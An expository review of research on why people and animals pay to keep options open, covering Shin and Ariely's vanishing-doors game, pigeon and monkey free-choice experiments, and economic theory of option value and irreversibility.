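# Paying to keep choices available: the evidence from humans and animals

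## What it means to pay for a choice

People and animals often act to keep an option open, or to reach a situation where they can choose, even when they must give something up to do so. Psychologists and economists have studied this behaviour in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons, in experiments since at least the 1970s. Much of it is sensible, because alternatives are useful to anyone whose needs may change. Some of it is harder to explain, because the person or animal gives something up to have alternatives and then never uses them.

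In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors. Each player had 100 clicks. Clicking a door opened a room, and each further click inside the room paid 3 cents on average. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. In one version of the game, the doors a player neglected shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit, but a single click on a door before then restored it to full width. A player who left the blue room to restore the red door and then came back used two clicks, which would have earned her about 6 cents on average if she had stayed. Players in this version gave up 14 percent of what they could have earned by staying in one room, compared with 8 percent for players whose doors never shrank.

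She may have paid the 6 cents for what was behind the red door. All three rooms paid the same on average, but nobody had told her that, and for all she knew a room she had hardly tried was better. Shin and Ariely acknowledge that because players had to switch rooms to learn about them, the lost earnings in this first experiment do not prove that anyone behaved irrationally. She may instead have paid to keep the door available to click on.

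### Options, menus and two kinds of value

An option is an action or outcome that an agent (here, a person or an animal) can still choose later. A menu is the set of options available at one moment. The red door is an option for as long as it stays on the screen. When it disappears, the menu gets shorter, even if the player would never have gone through it again.

A free choice is a situation with two or more rewarded responses to pick from, and a forced choice has only one. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) use the terms this way for pigeons in *Free-Choice Preference When One Alternative Is Rarely or Never Chosen*. Only rewarded responses count, so a pigeon that can peck either a green disc or a red disc still has a forced choice if only pecks on green ever bring food.

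Choice also differs from control. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) defines choice as selecting from more than one alternative and control as the ability to produce a desired result predictably. Someone picking between two slot machines has a choice but very little control. A monkey with one lever that reliably stops an unpleasant noise has plenty of control but a forced choice, in the sense just given.

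An option has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it leads to. Catania, de Souza and Ono give the example of a diner who almost always orders seafood and is choosing between two restaurants. One serves seafood and meat, the other serves only seafood, and they are otherwise equally good. If she slightly prefers the first, the reason may be that she will have a better dinner there on the rare evening when she wants meat. If she never wanted meat, the fish never ran out and her tastes never changed, the longer menu could not improve her dinner. Any remaining preference for the first restaurant would reflect the intrinsic value of choice, which is the value an agent's behaviour shows it places on choosing, beyond any improvement in outcomes.

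Under this definition, a taste for choosing is whatever preference remains after the practical advantages of choosing are subtracted, so an experimenter who overlooks an advantage will mistake it for a taste for choosing. The definition also concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether a pigeon enjoys choosing and where the behaviour came from. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, suggest that an animal may have learned that free choices more often contain what it wants at the moment, or that evolution may have favoured animals that lean towards free choices. A taste for choosing could therefore have developed because it was useful in the past, even if it brings no practical benefit in the experiment.

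*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) offers a practical way to tell whether people value choice as a means or as an end. If people seek choices out of curiosity, or because they are still looking for the best reward, their wish to choose should weaken once they have nothing left to find out. A preference that holds steady after they know every payoff is harder to explain as a means.

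### What counts as paying

Subjects in these experiments pay with effort, money or forgone reward. An animal pays with effort when it has to press a lever more times or push a heavier door to get where it wants to go. Englund and Cronin recommend such tests for finding out what animals in human care value, because the time an animal spends with something can be a poor guide to how hard it would work to reach it.

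With people, the clearest form of payment is money. In a later version of the door game, Shin and Ariely deducted 3 cents for each change of room, on top of the lost click. The lost click is a forgone reward, because a click used on a door can't earn anything inside a room, but nothing is deducted from the player's account. People may give forgone rewards less weight than fees. A player who overlooks the lost click is not knowingly giving anything up, so the experimenters added a charge that she could see on the screen.

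An animal pays nothing when it prefers one of two equally rewarded options. Suppose a pigeon can get the same grain after the same wait in either of two places, and it goes more often to the one with two working discs. It has shown a preference but given up nothing, because the other place would have brought it no more grain. This equal-reward test can't show whether the pigeon would still go there for 5 percent less grain, no matter how much data is collected.

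Paying to keep an option is worthwhile when the payment is less than the option value, which is the gain in expected outcome from being able to choose later instead of committing now. This value can be large. To show that people keep too many options, an experimenter therefore needs both evidence that they paid and an estimate of what the options were worth.

One condition in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues is a borderline case between preferring a choice and paying for one. The forced option always gives a reward. The free option offers two pictures, one of which always gives a reward and one of which never does. The best available reward is the same for both options, but a player who takes the free one runs a small risk of picking the wrong picture by mistake and earning less.

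### The concurrent-chains procedure

Animals cannot say which situation they prefer, and counting their responses can be misleading. Pigeons learn to peck at whatever rate a feeder rewards. If one feeder rewards only rapid pecking and another only slow pecking, a pigeon with access to both will peck more at the first, whichever it prefers.

*Freedom and knowledge* (Catania, 1975) compared free with forced choice using the concurrent-chains procedure, which separates a pigeon's preference for a situation from the effect of the feeding rules there on how fast it pecks. The procedure has two stages. In the first, the pigeon faces two white discs. Pecking them brings no food, but at unpredictable moments, and on equal terms for both discs, a peck opens the second stage for that disc. The left disc leads to situation A and the right disc to situation B. The pigeon then works for food under the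 rules of that situation, and afterwards the first stage returns. The experimenter measures preference by how the pigeon divided its pecks in the first stage. If two-thirds went to the left disc, the pigeon has a two-to-one preference for A. The measure leaves out how fast the pigeon pecked inside A or B, because that depends on the feeding rules.

Other explanations survive the two stages and need arrangements of their own. A pigeon might simply like a busier display. Catania and Sagvolden therefore lit four discs in both second stages, three green and one red for the free choice, one green and three red for the forced choice, with food only for pecks on green. The number of lights is equal and so is the number of colours. Even the information in the display, measured in bits, is equal, because a three-to-one mixture has the same entropy whichever colour is in the majority:

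H = −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

The free-choice display does still contain more of the colour that goes with food, and this design cannot remove that difference.

Pigeons also have favourite sides. To account for this, Catania, de Souza and Ono repeatedly swapped the two situations, A and B, between sides within a session, and marked the first-stage discs with circles or plus signs to signal which arrangement was in force. In their worked example, the left disc receives 64 percent of the pecks when it leads to A and 28 percent when it leads to B. The difference of 36 points is the effect of A. The midpoint, 46 percent, shows a slight bias to the right that is unrelated to either situation.

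With people, a card or a worksheet usually replaces the disc. Touching one card lets a child pick a snack from a plate, while touching another gets the child a snack the experimenter picked. Often a third card leads to an empty plate, which helps identify participants who touch cards at random. In *Choice versus no choice*, Kim, Morris and colleagues (2024) reviewed 38 articles from behaviour-analytic journals and found 22 experiments that measured whether people preferred to choose, 18 of which relied on first-stage selections.

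### The yoked control

An agent that chooses for itself tends to get what it likes. For example, a monkey that sets the order of its own tasks will probably pick an order that suits it, and it may then prefer setting the order because of the order it gets. A yoked control is a comparison condition that copies the outcomes of an earlier free choice but doesn't let the agent choose.

In *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (2014), Perdue, Evans and colleagues gave capuchin and rhesus monkeys a set of computer tasks. Each trial began with two icons. One let the monkey choose the order of the tasks, and the other started them in an order set by the computer. Englund and Cronin describe a yoked version in which the computer's order matched the monkey's own previous selections. If a monkey picked the choice icon in this version, a better task order could not explain why.

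Repeating the outcomes of a monkey's earlier free choices is a good yoked control only to the extent that those outcomes keep their value. An order that suited the monkey on Monday may not suit it on Tuesday, and the monkey can adjust only when it is free to choose. The problem is worse in the older form of the design, in which one animal's responses determine what a second animal receives at the same moments. Because animals differ in what they want and when they want it, rewards timed to the first animal's appetite may not suit the second. This alone could produce a difference between the two groups.

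### Bandit tasks

The door game is a type of bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In a bandit task, a player chooses repeatedly among sources of reward and must learn their average payoffs by trying them. Each try yields a reward and some information about its source, but a player who always returns to the best source so far may never find a better one. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, treat the door game as a variant of this dilemma between exploring and exploiting.

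People may also return to a neglected option because they want to learn something useful about it. An experimenter who sets the payoffs knows how much there is to learn, and can run two versions of the game to test this explanation. In one, every option stays available. In the other, called a vanishing-options task, an option disappears if the player leaves it unchosen for too long. Players should search for information in both versions, but aversion to option loss, the tendency to do more to keep an option from disappearing than its expected payoff justifies, should produce extra switching only in the second.

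Shin and Ariely explain why that comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a player needs 15 clicks in a room to judge it. If the doors are permanent, she can try the rooms one after another and change rooms only twice. If the doors can vanish, she has to keep going back while she is still learning, and needs at least six changes. The four extra changes are a sensible way to learn about the rooms. The experimenters therefore also let some players practise beforehand and told others how the payoffs were distributed. If players were switching more in order to learn, either measure should reduce the extra switching.

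### Willingness to pay

People can tell a researcher that they value choice, or pick the longer of two menus when both pay the same, without giving anything up. Their preference might therefore be too weak for them to pay anything for it. A test of willingness to pay with real stakes can rule this out. The simplest version charges a fixed fee, such as the 3 cents in the door game, but it shows only whether people will pay that much.

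To find the price itself, an experimenter can sweeten the alternative until the subject no longer cares which one she gets. Munuera and colleagues offered players a free option with two pictures, the better of which paid with probability 0.75 throughout. The forced option had a single picture, which paid with probability 0.75 in one block of trials, 0.85 in the next and 0.95 in the last. Let p* be the forced probability at which a player takes the two options equally often. Then, if she always picks the better picture when free to choose,

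price of the choice = p* − 0.75

A hypothetical player who is indifferent at 0.80 gives up five rewards in every hundred trials to choose for herself.

A player who chooses the free pictures because she wrongly thinks they pay better is not paying for choice, so the experimenters trained everyone on both options first and afterwards asked them to estimate how often each picture paid. A bored participant who presses keys at random takes both options equally often at every probability, so p* means something only if a participant's preference for the free option falls as the forced one improves.

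Experimenters can put a price on a decision right in the same way. A decision right is the authority to make a decision oneself rather than have another person or a machine make it.

### Putting off choices and removing them

Shin and Ariely end their paper with several questions, two of which concern behaviour that fits badly with a simple taste for options. One is about choice deferral, which means postponing or declining a choice when acceptable options are available. A shopper who looks at three good coats and leaves without one has kept all three options for another day, but she still has no coat. This could be an extreme form of keeping options open. It could equally come from the opposite motive, if she finds choosing unpleasant and left to avoid it.

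The other question is when people will want to eliminate options. A commitment device is a way for an agent to restrict or penalise its own future options. A smoker who promises a friend 100 dollars if he lights another cigarette deliberately makes one of his own options worse. If an extra option were always worth something, the promise would only harm him. Presumably he makes it because he does not trust himself to resist smoking later.

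## When keeping an option open is worth its cost

An agent who trusts her later self has no need to remove options, but she still has to decide how much an extra one is worth. Suppose she can take A, which pays 10 for certain, or B, which will turn out to pay either 0 or 16 with equal chance. If she has to commit today she takes A, because B pays only 8 on average. If she can wait until she knows what B pays, she takes B when it pays 16 and A when B pays 0, and earns 13 on average:

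½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13

Keeping B open is therefore worth up to 3. If B could pay only 0 or 9, she would take A whatever she learned, and keeping B open would be worth nothing.

Now suppose she pays 2 to keep the version of B that may pay 16. Half the time B pays 0, so she takes A and ends up with 8, instead of the 10 she would have had by committing to A at once. The other half of the time she takes B and ends up with 14. Her average is 11, which is more than 10, so the payment was sensible even when she ended up taking A.

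### Not knowing what one will want

In this example the agent is unsure what B will pay. She may also be unsure what she will want. Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962) is an early economic paper on the subject, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave it a formal theory. His agent first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. A menu is worth the expected value of its best item across the tastes she might turn out to have:

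V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

Here s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how much she would value item x if she had that taste. For each taste, she takes the value of the best item in the menu M, then adds up these values, weighted by probability.

Suppose a diner who almost always orders seafood has a 90 percent chance of wanting seafood tonight and a 10 percent chance of wanting meat. She values a dinner she wants at 10 and the other one at 4. A seafood restaurant is then worth 9.4 to her, a meat restaurant 4.6, and a restaurant that serves both 10, so she prefers the combined menu to either one alone.

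Kreps worked in the other direction, from preferences to the formula. He assumed that the agent ranks menus consistently and never prefers a menu to a longer one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding meat to a seafood menu makes it no better for her, adding meat to any longer menu that includes the seafood makes that menu no better either. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if she were using the formula for some set of possible tastes, whether or not she has any such tastes in mind.

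A taste for choosing is very hard to detect. Someone who simply likes long menus may rank them by the number of dishes. So will someone who thinks she will want only one of ten dishes, with each equally likely to be the one, because a menu of three has a 3 in 10 chance of including it and a menu of four has a 4 in 10 chance. An observer who sees only which menus they choose can't tell these two people apart.

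Later theorists narrowed down what an observer can infer from menu choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, gave the agent a richer set of things to choose from, so that her choices determine an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. They also allowed her to prefer a shorter menu at times, as someone who fears temptation might. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, addressed another ambiguity. In the earlier models, menu choices do not separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. The diner's extra 0.6 could come from a 10 percent chance of gaining 6 or a 1 percent chance of gaining 60. Sadowski let menu choices vary with outside events that carry information, so that an observer can also infer how likely the agent thinks each taste is.

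### Decisions that cannot be undone

Economists reached a similar result when studying environmental policy. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about how much an activity will harm the environment often justifies restricting it somewhat. Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the wild valley back after building the dam.

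Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. Let W be the value of wild land in the second period and D the value of developed land. Nobody knows W or D yet, but everyone will know them when the second period starts. A planner who leaves the land alone can then take whichever is larger, so on average she can expect E[max(W, D)]. An analyst who fills in today's averages instead gets max(E[W], E[D]). The difference is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value:

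quasi-option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used the averages of uncertain future benefits. Doing so can undervalue waiting but never overvalue it, because a planner who waits can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. This is true even when the benefits are measured in money, so it doesn't require the planner to dislike risk.

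Quasi-option value is how much more she gains by waiting and learning than by waiting without learning. It is not always the most she should pay to keep the choice open, because committing today can have its own advantages. Suppose A earns her 12 if she takes it now and 10 if she takes it later. Waiting and learning earns her 13 on average, which is 3 more than waiting without learning, so the quasi-option value is still 3. But it is only 1 more than she would earn by committing now, so she should pay at most 1. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's quantity from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

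The practical importance of these values varies widely. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty there justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents implicitly required compensation for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more. That compensation came to over 75 percent of their average willingness to pay.

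### The conditions for a positive value

When A is better on average and committing early brings no bonus, the option value of keeping B has a simple form:

option value = E[max(B − A, 0)]

The value of keeping B open is the chance that B beats A, multiplied by the average margin when it does. In the opening example it is ½ × 6 = 3. The value is positive only if B might beat A and the agent would find out in time to act on it.

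Uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile only if the chooser can learn more before deciding. Someone who will learn what an option yields only after choosing gains nothing by waiting. The OECD chapter points out that delay is useless when nothing can resolve the ignorance. Fisher adds that, conversely, information about the land is useful only to a planner who can still postpone the decision.

What she learns must also be able to change her decision. Suppose that instead of seeing B's payoff she gets a forecast that is right 75 percent of the time. After a good forecast B is worth 12 on average, so she takes it, and after a bad one she takes A. She earns 11 on average, so keeping B open is worth 1. If the forecast is right only 60 percent of the time, B is worth just 9.6 on average even after a good forecast. She would take A either way, so she should pay nothing to keep B open, even though the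 forecast is informative.

She also needs time to use the option. In Shin and Ariely's game, a player with one click left can't gain by restoring a door, however good the room behind it, because clicking on a door earns nothing. Paying to keep B also makes sense only if losing it would be hard to reverse, since she would have no reason to pay now if she could get B back free whenever she wanted it.

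### Volatility, time and the cost of waiting

Keeping B open becomes more valuable when its payoffs spread further apart, even if its average stays the same:

| What B may pay, with equal chance | Average | Value of keeping B when A pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 or 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 or 16 | 8 | 3 |
| −8 or 24 | 8 | 7 |

The agent can turn B down when it is bad, so a worse bad outcome doesn't hurt her, while a better good outcome adds to her gain. The value of keeping both options open depends on how much the difference between A and B can change. If both rose and fell together by the same amounts, the better one would stay better, and she could commit to it at once.

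Moxnes, in *System Dynamics and Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an investor choosing between a power station that burns only oil and a more expensive one that can switch between oil and gas. If the two fuels always cost the same, the investor should buy the cheaper station. If their prices fluctuate independently around the same average, the flexible station can run on whichever fuel is cheaper, and if prices fluctuate enough, it is worth the extra cost. Delays in switching reduce this advantage, because the price may have moved back by the time the new fuel arrives.

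A longer horizon gives B more time to overtake A. Suppose B is worth 8 today and moves up or down by 4 each month with equal chance, while A stays at 10. If the agent must choose after one month, B will be worth 4 or 12, and keeping it open is worth 1. Keeping it open is worth 1.5 with two months and about 2.4 with four. A longer horizon can also let her use the same discovery more often. If she learns that B is worth 16 and can then take it ten times, she gains 60 instead of 6.

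More time may also mean more payments. Keeping B for four months is worth about 2.4 in total, so she would lose by paying a fee of 1 a month for all four. She can do better by reconsidering each month and dropping B once its chances no longer justify the fee. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states the rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information that would arrive in the meantime.

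Moxnes simulated this trade-off for a coal-fired power station whose climate damage becomes clear only over 150 years. He chose the numbers so that building at once would break even on average. The simulated investor waited until the estimated damage fell below a threshold, which rose gradually over the years. When the threshold started at 60 percent of the first damage estimate, the average net value was 5.55 times the station's yearly benefit. An investor who started at 20 percent avoided more bad projects but delayed good ones for so long that the average fell to 4.12. An investor who started at almost 100 percent built too readily and averaged 3.76. The simulation was too noisy to locate the best threshold precisely, but waiting too long and building too soon both lowered the average.

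### Why paying rarely proves a mistake

An experimenter who fixes the payoffs can calculate what an option is really worth, but participants act on their own beliefs, which may differ. A player in the door game might spend two clicks, worth about 6 cents, to keep the red door. She thinks there is one chance in ten that the red room will start paying 5 cents a click instead of 3 for the last 40 clicks, and that she would hear about it. The expected gain is about 8 cents, so she should pay. If the experimenter has ruled out any such change, the player loses 6 cents because her expectation was wrong, even though she weighed costs against benefits correctly.

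A participant who is told that the payoffs are fixed may still have reason to pay to keep an option open. She can doubt the instructions, and a one in ten chance that they are false justifies paying the same 6 cents. Even a complete list of payoffs would leave some reason for caution. Nehring (1999) connects the preference for flexibility with contingencies that people expect to arise but cannot foresee. Someone used to surprises may sensibly pay to prepare for one she can't describe, and she is unlikely to lose that habit during a few minutes in a laboratory. This caution is even harder to rule out in animals, because experimenters can't tell them that a feeder will keep working.

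### Different tests for waste and for intrinsic value

A payment is wasteful when it exceeds the option's value given the agent's own beliefs about payoffs, probabilities and the time left. To show waste, an experimenter has to measure those beliefs separately, for instance by asking for estimates and paying for accurate ones, and show that the participant understood the price. She should judge the payments by their average result over many repetitions, because even a sensible buyer of options often pays for one she never uses.

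Paying to keep an option is most clearly wasteful when that option can never be the best choice. If a participant knows that A pays 10 and B pays either 0 or 9, any payment to keep B is wasteful, whatever she thinks the odds are. The experimenter doesn't have to estimate probabilities, but does need good evidence that the participant believes B can't pay more than 9.

Some evidence suggests that people seek flexibility when it is more useful, which counts against the view that paying for it is generally wasteful. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave participants a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision. When participants expected more information before the second decision, they chose positions in the first that were easier to reverse, as Henry's theory predicts. They may still have paid too much for flexibility overall,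 because the direction of their response doesn't show whether its size was right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prediction fails for people who are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time, so a participant who doesn't seek more flexibility when information is coming has not necessarily made a mistake.

Testing whether choice has intrinsic value requires a different experiment, which makes the option value zero and checks whether the agent still prefers to choose. The agent doesn't have to give anything up, so a pigeon's preference for two working discs over one can show intrinsic value even if the pigeon wastes nothing.

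People can also overpay to keep an option without valuing choice for its own sake. Someone who pays 4 to keep the B that may pay 16 has overpaid by 1, perhaps because she miscalculated. If that is the only reason, she would stop paying once someone showed her the arithmetic. If she keeps paying after she has understood the arithmetic and seen her losses, miscalculation is a poor explanation. She may value choosing for its own sake, or she may simply dislike seeing an option disappear. To separate these two motives, an experimenter has to let her choose whether to have a choice in a setting where no option is about to disappear.

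## Experiments with doors that disappear

A player in the door game can avoid paying for options by staying in one room until her clicks run out. If all the rooms pay the same on average, no other strategy earns more. Shin and Ariely ran four experiments to find out why players kept switching rooms, and why they switched more often when the doors could vanish.

The three doors were red, blue and green, and for some players they were permanent. For the others, each click narrowed the two doors they weren't using by 1/15 of their original width. These players read the rules for shrinking, restoring and losing doors before they started. A counter showed everyone how many clicks were left. Everyone had instructions to make as much money as possible, and players kept what they earned.

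### More switching when doors shrink

The first experiment, with 157 participants, used the 100-click version in which every room paid an average of 3 cents a click. Payoffs stayed close to 3 cents in one room, varied more in another, and were usually low but occasionally high in the third. Players with shrinking doors switched rooms 16.70 times on average, compared with 7.47 times for those with permanent doors, and this extra switching explains why they lost more earnings.

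A player can keep all three doors for the whole game with only about 14 switches by moving to the next room every seven clicks. No door then goes more than 14 clicks without a visit. The average player with shrinking doors switched more often than that, so at least some of the switching had another purpose, such as looking for a better room.

The timing of the switches suggests that the threat of losing doors mattered too. Players with permanent doors switched most during their first ten clicks, as people would if they were exploring. Players with shrinking doors switched most during the second ten, when neglected doors first came close to vanishing. They also switched more than players with permanent doors in the last ten clicks of the game (1.27 times against 0.75), even though a door saved that late could be used for nine clicks at most.

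### What players knew about the payoffs

In the second experiment, Shin and Ariely varied how much players knew about the rooms in advance. The 105 players had 50 clicks each, and every room paid 6 cents on average. A third of the conditions gave players no information. In another third, players first practised in the same rooms for 50 unpaid clicks. In the rest, the experimenters told players that all three rooms had the same average payoff and showed them a graph of the three payoff distributions, without saying which room had which distribution.

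In this last condition, the option value is close to zero. A player who cared only about her average earnings could gain nothing by moving, but one who preferred steady payoffs, or occasional big ones, might still look for the room that offered them.

Players with information switched less overall, but shrinking doors still made them switch more. The experimenters found no significant difference in the size of this effect between players with and without information, but with six groups of about 17 people each, they could easily have missed a moderate one. A few participants who wanted to finish quickly never switched, which made the averages noisier.

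Because learners have to return to shrinking doors more often, the experimenters also used three further measures to separate learning from overinvestment:

| Measure | What it counts | Shrinking doors | Permanent doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecking | Trips to another room for a single click there before returning | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Elimination point | The click after which a player stopped visiting the first room she gave up | 27.14 | 9.8 |
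| Click investment | Clicks invested before settling in one room | 10.07 | 4.49 |

Pecking is the hardest of these to explain as learning. The player uses one click to leave, one to sample the other room and one to return. The middle click still pays, so she loses about 12 cents on average and gets one more sample of a random payoff. But players with shrinking doors averaged only 0.36 of these trips, so at least 64 percent of them never made one, and pecking can explain only a small part of the extra switching.

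The difference in elimination points is larger but easier to explain. A player might want to spend ten clicks in each room and then return to the best one. With permanent doors, she can leave the first room after ten clicks and may never go back. With shrinking doors, she has to keep all three rooms available until she has finished comparing them, at about click 30. A sensible learner could therefore produce a gap much like the one in the table. But practice widened the gap, which counts against this explanation because practiced players should have had less to learn.

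Click investment is difficult to interpret. A player cannot settle in one room before she has given up the first of the other two, so click investment should be at least as high as the elimination point. It is much lower in both conditions, so the measure must leave out some of the clicks made since the start of the game, but the experimenters do not say which.

### Adding a fee

Players may also have overlooked the lost click. *Opportunity Cost Neglect* describes experiments on a similar oversight, in which fewer people bought a product when the option of not buying was worded as keeping the money for other purchases.

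In the third experiment, Shin and Ariely gave 86 people 100 practice clicks and then 100 paid ones. In half of the conditions, people also paid the visible fee of 3 cents per switch. People again switched more when doors shrank, an average of 13.26 times against 5.36 when they didn't. The fee reduced average switching from 10.8 to 6.65, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). Shin and Ariely found no sign that the fee weakened the effect of shrinking doors.

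They write that the 3-cent fee doubled the cost of switching, because a click in a room was also worth 3 cents on average. But their table of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents in every room for this experiment. This can't be a single mistyped number, because the table also lists payoffs of 4 to 18 cents in one room, 6 to 13 in another and 0 to 20 in the third, which fit an average of 10, not 3. If the table is right, a switch cost 10 cents without the fee and 13 with it, an increase of 30 percent. Nothing else in the article settles which figure is correct.

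The discrepancy matters because the experimenters conclude that cost had little influence. Players who faced the fee switched 38 percent less, which is a fairly strong response to a doubled cost and a very strong one to a 30 percent increase. The experimenters also note that the test statistic for the fee (3.48) was much smaller than the one for shrinking doors (13.41), but that comparison depends on the size of the fee, and a fee of 20 cents might have reversed it. The experiment shows that people kept saving doors when they could see a charge for doing so, though they seem to have taken the price into account.

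### Bringing back doors that have vanished

A player might save a door because she wants to be able to use it later, or because she dislikes seeing it disappear. The fourth experiment, in which 91 people had 100 clicks each, was designed to separate these motives. In three of its five conditions, a small box appeared where a door had vanished. Clicking the box brought the door back and took the player into the room, for 0, 6 or 30 cents.

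When restoration is free, a player has no practical reason to save a door, because she can enter the room with one click even after the door vanishes, as if it were still there. If players want flexibility, they should therefore treat free restoration like permanent doors. Free restoration should make little difference if they dislike the disappearance itself, because the door still disappears.

| Doors | Average number of switches |
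|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.06 |
| Vanish for good | 12.76 |
| Vanish, restored for 0 cents | 10.38 |
| Vanish, restored for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| Vanish, restored for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could restore vanished doors for free switched significantly more than players whose doors never vanished (p = 0.016), and not significantly less than players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss played a larger role than a desire for flexibility, though they describe this as initial evidence.

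The experiment also tested whether players in the earlier experiments had kept all three rooms because the rooms' equal averages gave them no reason to drop any. This time the rooms paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and shrinking doors still increased switching. When another 35 people played with these unequal rooms, they switched an average of 10.13 times if the doors shrank and 4.26 times if they didn't.

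### How far the conclusion holds

Only the condition with free restoration gives a clean test. The experimenters treat all three restoration prices as preserving flexibility, but a player who must pay 30 cents to restore a door has good reason not to lose it. A short trip to save the door takes two clicks, which costs her about 7 cents if she is in the best room. If she expects to want the other room soon, saving its door is cheaper than restoring it. A desire for flexibility could therefore also explain frequent switching when restoration costs 30 cents.

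The experimenters found no significant difference among the three prices, and they take this as a sign that players were not weighing costs against benefits. But players switched least, on average, when restoration was free, as a desire for flexibility would predict. The degrees of freedom in the tests imply about 26 people in the free condition and 16 or 17 in each of the others. With groups that small, even a sizeable difference can fail to reach significance.

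Players switched doors an average of 6.06 times when doors were permanent, 12.76 times when doors could disappear, and 10.38 times when they could restore lost doors for free. Free restoration thus removed about a third of the extra switching, but that drop may be chance. It may also mean that some players wanted flexibility and others disliked losing doors, or that most players had both motives to some degree. The results are stronger evidence that flexibility was not the whole explanation than that it played no part.

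Players may not have fully believed in the restoration box, or may have overlooked it. It appeared only after a door had vanished, so someone who saved every door never saw it work and had to rely on the instructions. The experimenters do not report how often players used it. One visitor who tried an online version through the MIT Alumni Association in 2009 commented that they had switched more at first just to figure out the game. Laboratory participants knew more than that visitor, because they had read that doors could vanish, but they may still not have trusted what they had read once. An experimenter could test this by making every player lose and restore a door before the paid game begins.

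Players may also have saved doors out of boredom. Staying in one room means clicking in the same place up to 99 times, and reviving a shrinking door gives players something else to do. The instructions may have encouraged this, since players who are told how to revive doors could reasonably assume that doing so is part of playing well. Even players with permanent doors switched rooms an average of 0.75 times in their last ten clicks, when exploring had almost no remaining value, so some of the switching was probably idle.

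Boredom alone can't explain why shrinking doors roughly doubled the switching, because players with permanent doors had just as dull a task. Boredom could explain the difference only if something about the shrinking also attracted clicks. Shin and Ariely mention a separate experiment in which they varied how visually striking the disappearance was and saw no effect on behaviour. This makes it less likely that the shrinking doors just caught players' eyes, but players may still have seen saving doors as their job. A better control would include a shrinking door to a room that players knew was empty. If they saved that door too, they would need a reason other than what was behind it.

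### Loss aversion and attachment to options

The dislike of losing doors resembles loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion is a common explanation for the endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. A player loses the chance to earn anything in the red room if its door vanishes, even though she does not own the room as she might own a mug.

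Shin and Ariely use the broader phrase "aversion to loss" because their explanation doesn't require players to compare losses with gains. But Shin calls the mechanism a type of loss aversion in the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Three essays in marketing* (2005), which includes the same experiments. The experiments can't show which description is better, because no condition compared losing a door with gaining an equally valuable one.

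The experimenters suggest that players acted to avoid the pain of losing options, not for the pleasure of having them. They base this on the finding that players switched more when lost doors could be restored for free than when doors were permanent. But a player who enjoys having three doors available would behave the same way, because she has to keep visiting doors that shrink but can keep permanent ones without doing anything. Counting clicks therefore can't show which motive a player had.

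Carmon, Wertenbroch and Zeelenberg (2003), in *Option Attachment*, propose that people who think closely about their options begin to feel as if they already own them. Choosing one then feels like losing the others, even though they never had them. This should make people uncomfortable after they choose, and make the rejected option seem more attractive than it did before.

Most of their nine experiments asked participants to imagine how other people would feel. In one, two women in a restaurant both choose ice cream over chocolate cake. One has had both desserts in front of her during the meal, while the other has only read about them on the menu. Participants expected the first woman to feel worse about giving up the cake, by 2.27 points on a ten-point scale, and expected the cake's appeal to have grown more for her. The pattern was the same in stories where a character had thought about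 a holiday for two months rather than two days, or had to give up two destinations rather than one. These answers show what people believe about attachment, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Two of the experiments involved real choices. In the more informative one, Carmon and colleagues asked 88 business students in France to list and rank four music CDs they wanted, and then used the third and fourth on each list. Half of the students first considered what they found appealing about each of the two CDs. Half chose which one to receive, while the others learned that chance would decide. The experimenters then asked those who had chosen how much they would pay for the CD they had given up, and asked the others how much they would pay for the one they had ranked fourth.

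Students who had thought about the appeal of the CDs and then chosen between them would pay 17.31 euros on average for the one they had rejected. In the other three groups, the average was between 11.68 and 11.96 euros. The price rose only when students did both, as the theory predicts. Ratings of the CD that students had ranked higher hardly differed between the groups, so thinking about both CDs had not simply made both more attractive. In the other real choice, 43 university employees considered restaurant coupons, and their ratings of the rejected coupon followed a similar pattern.

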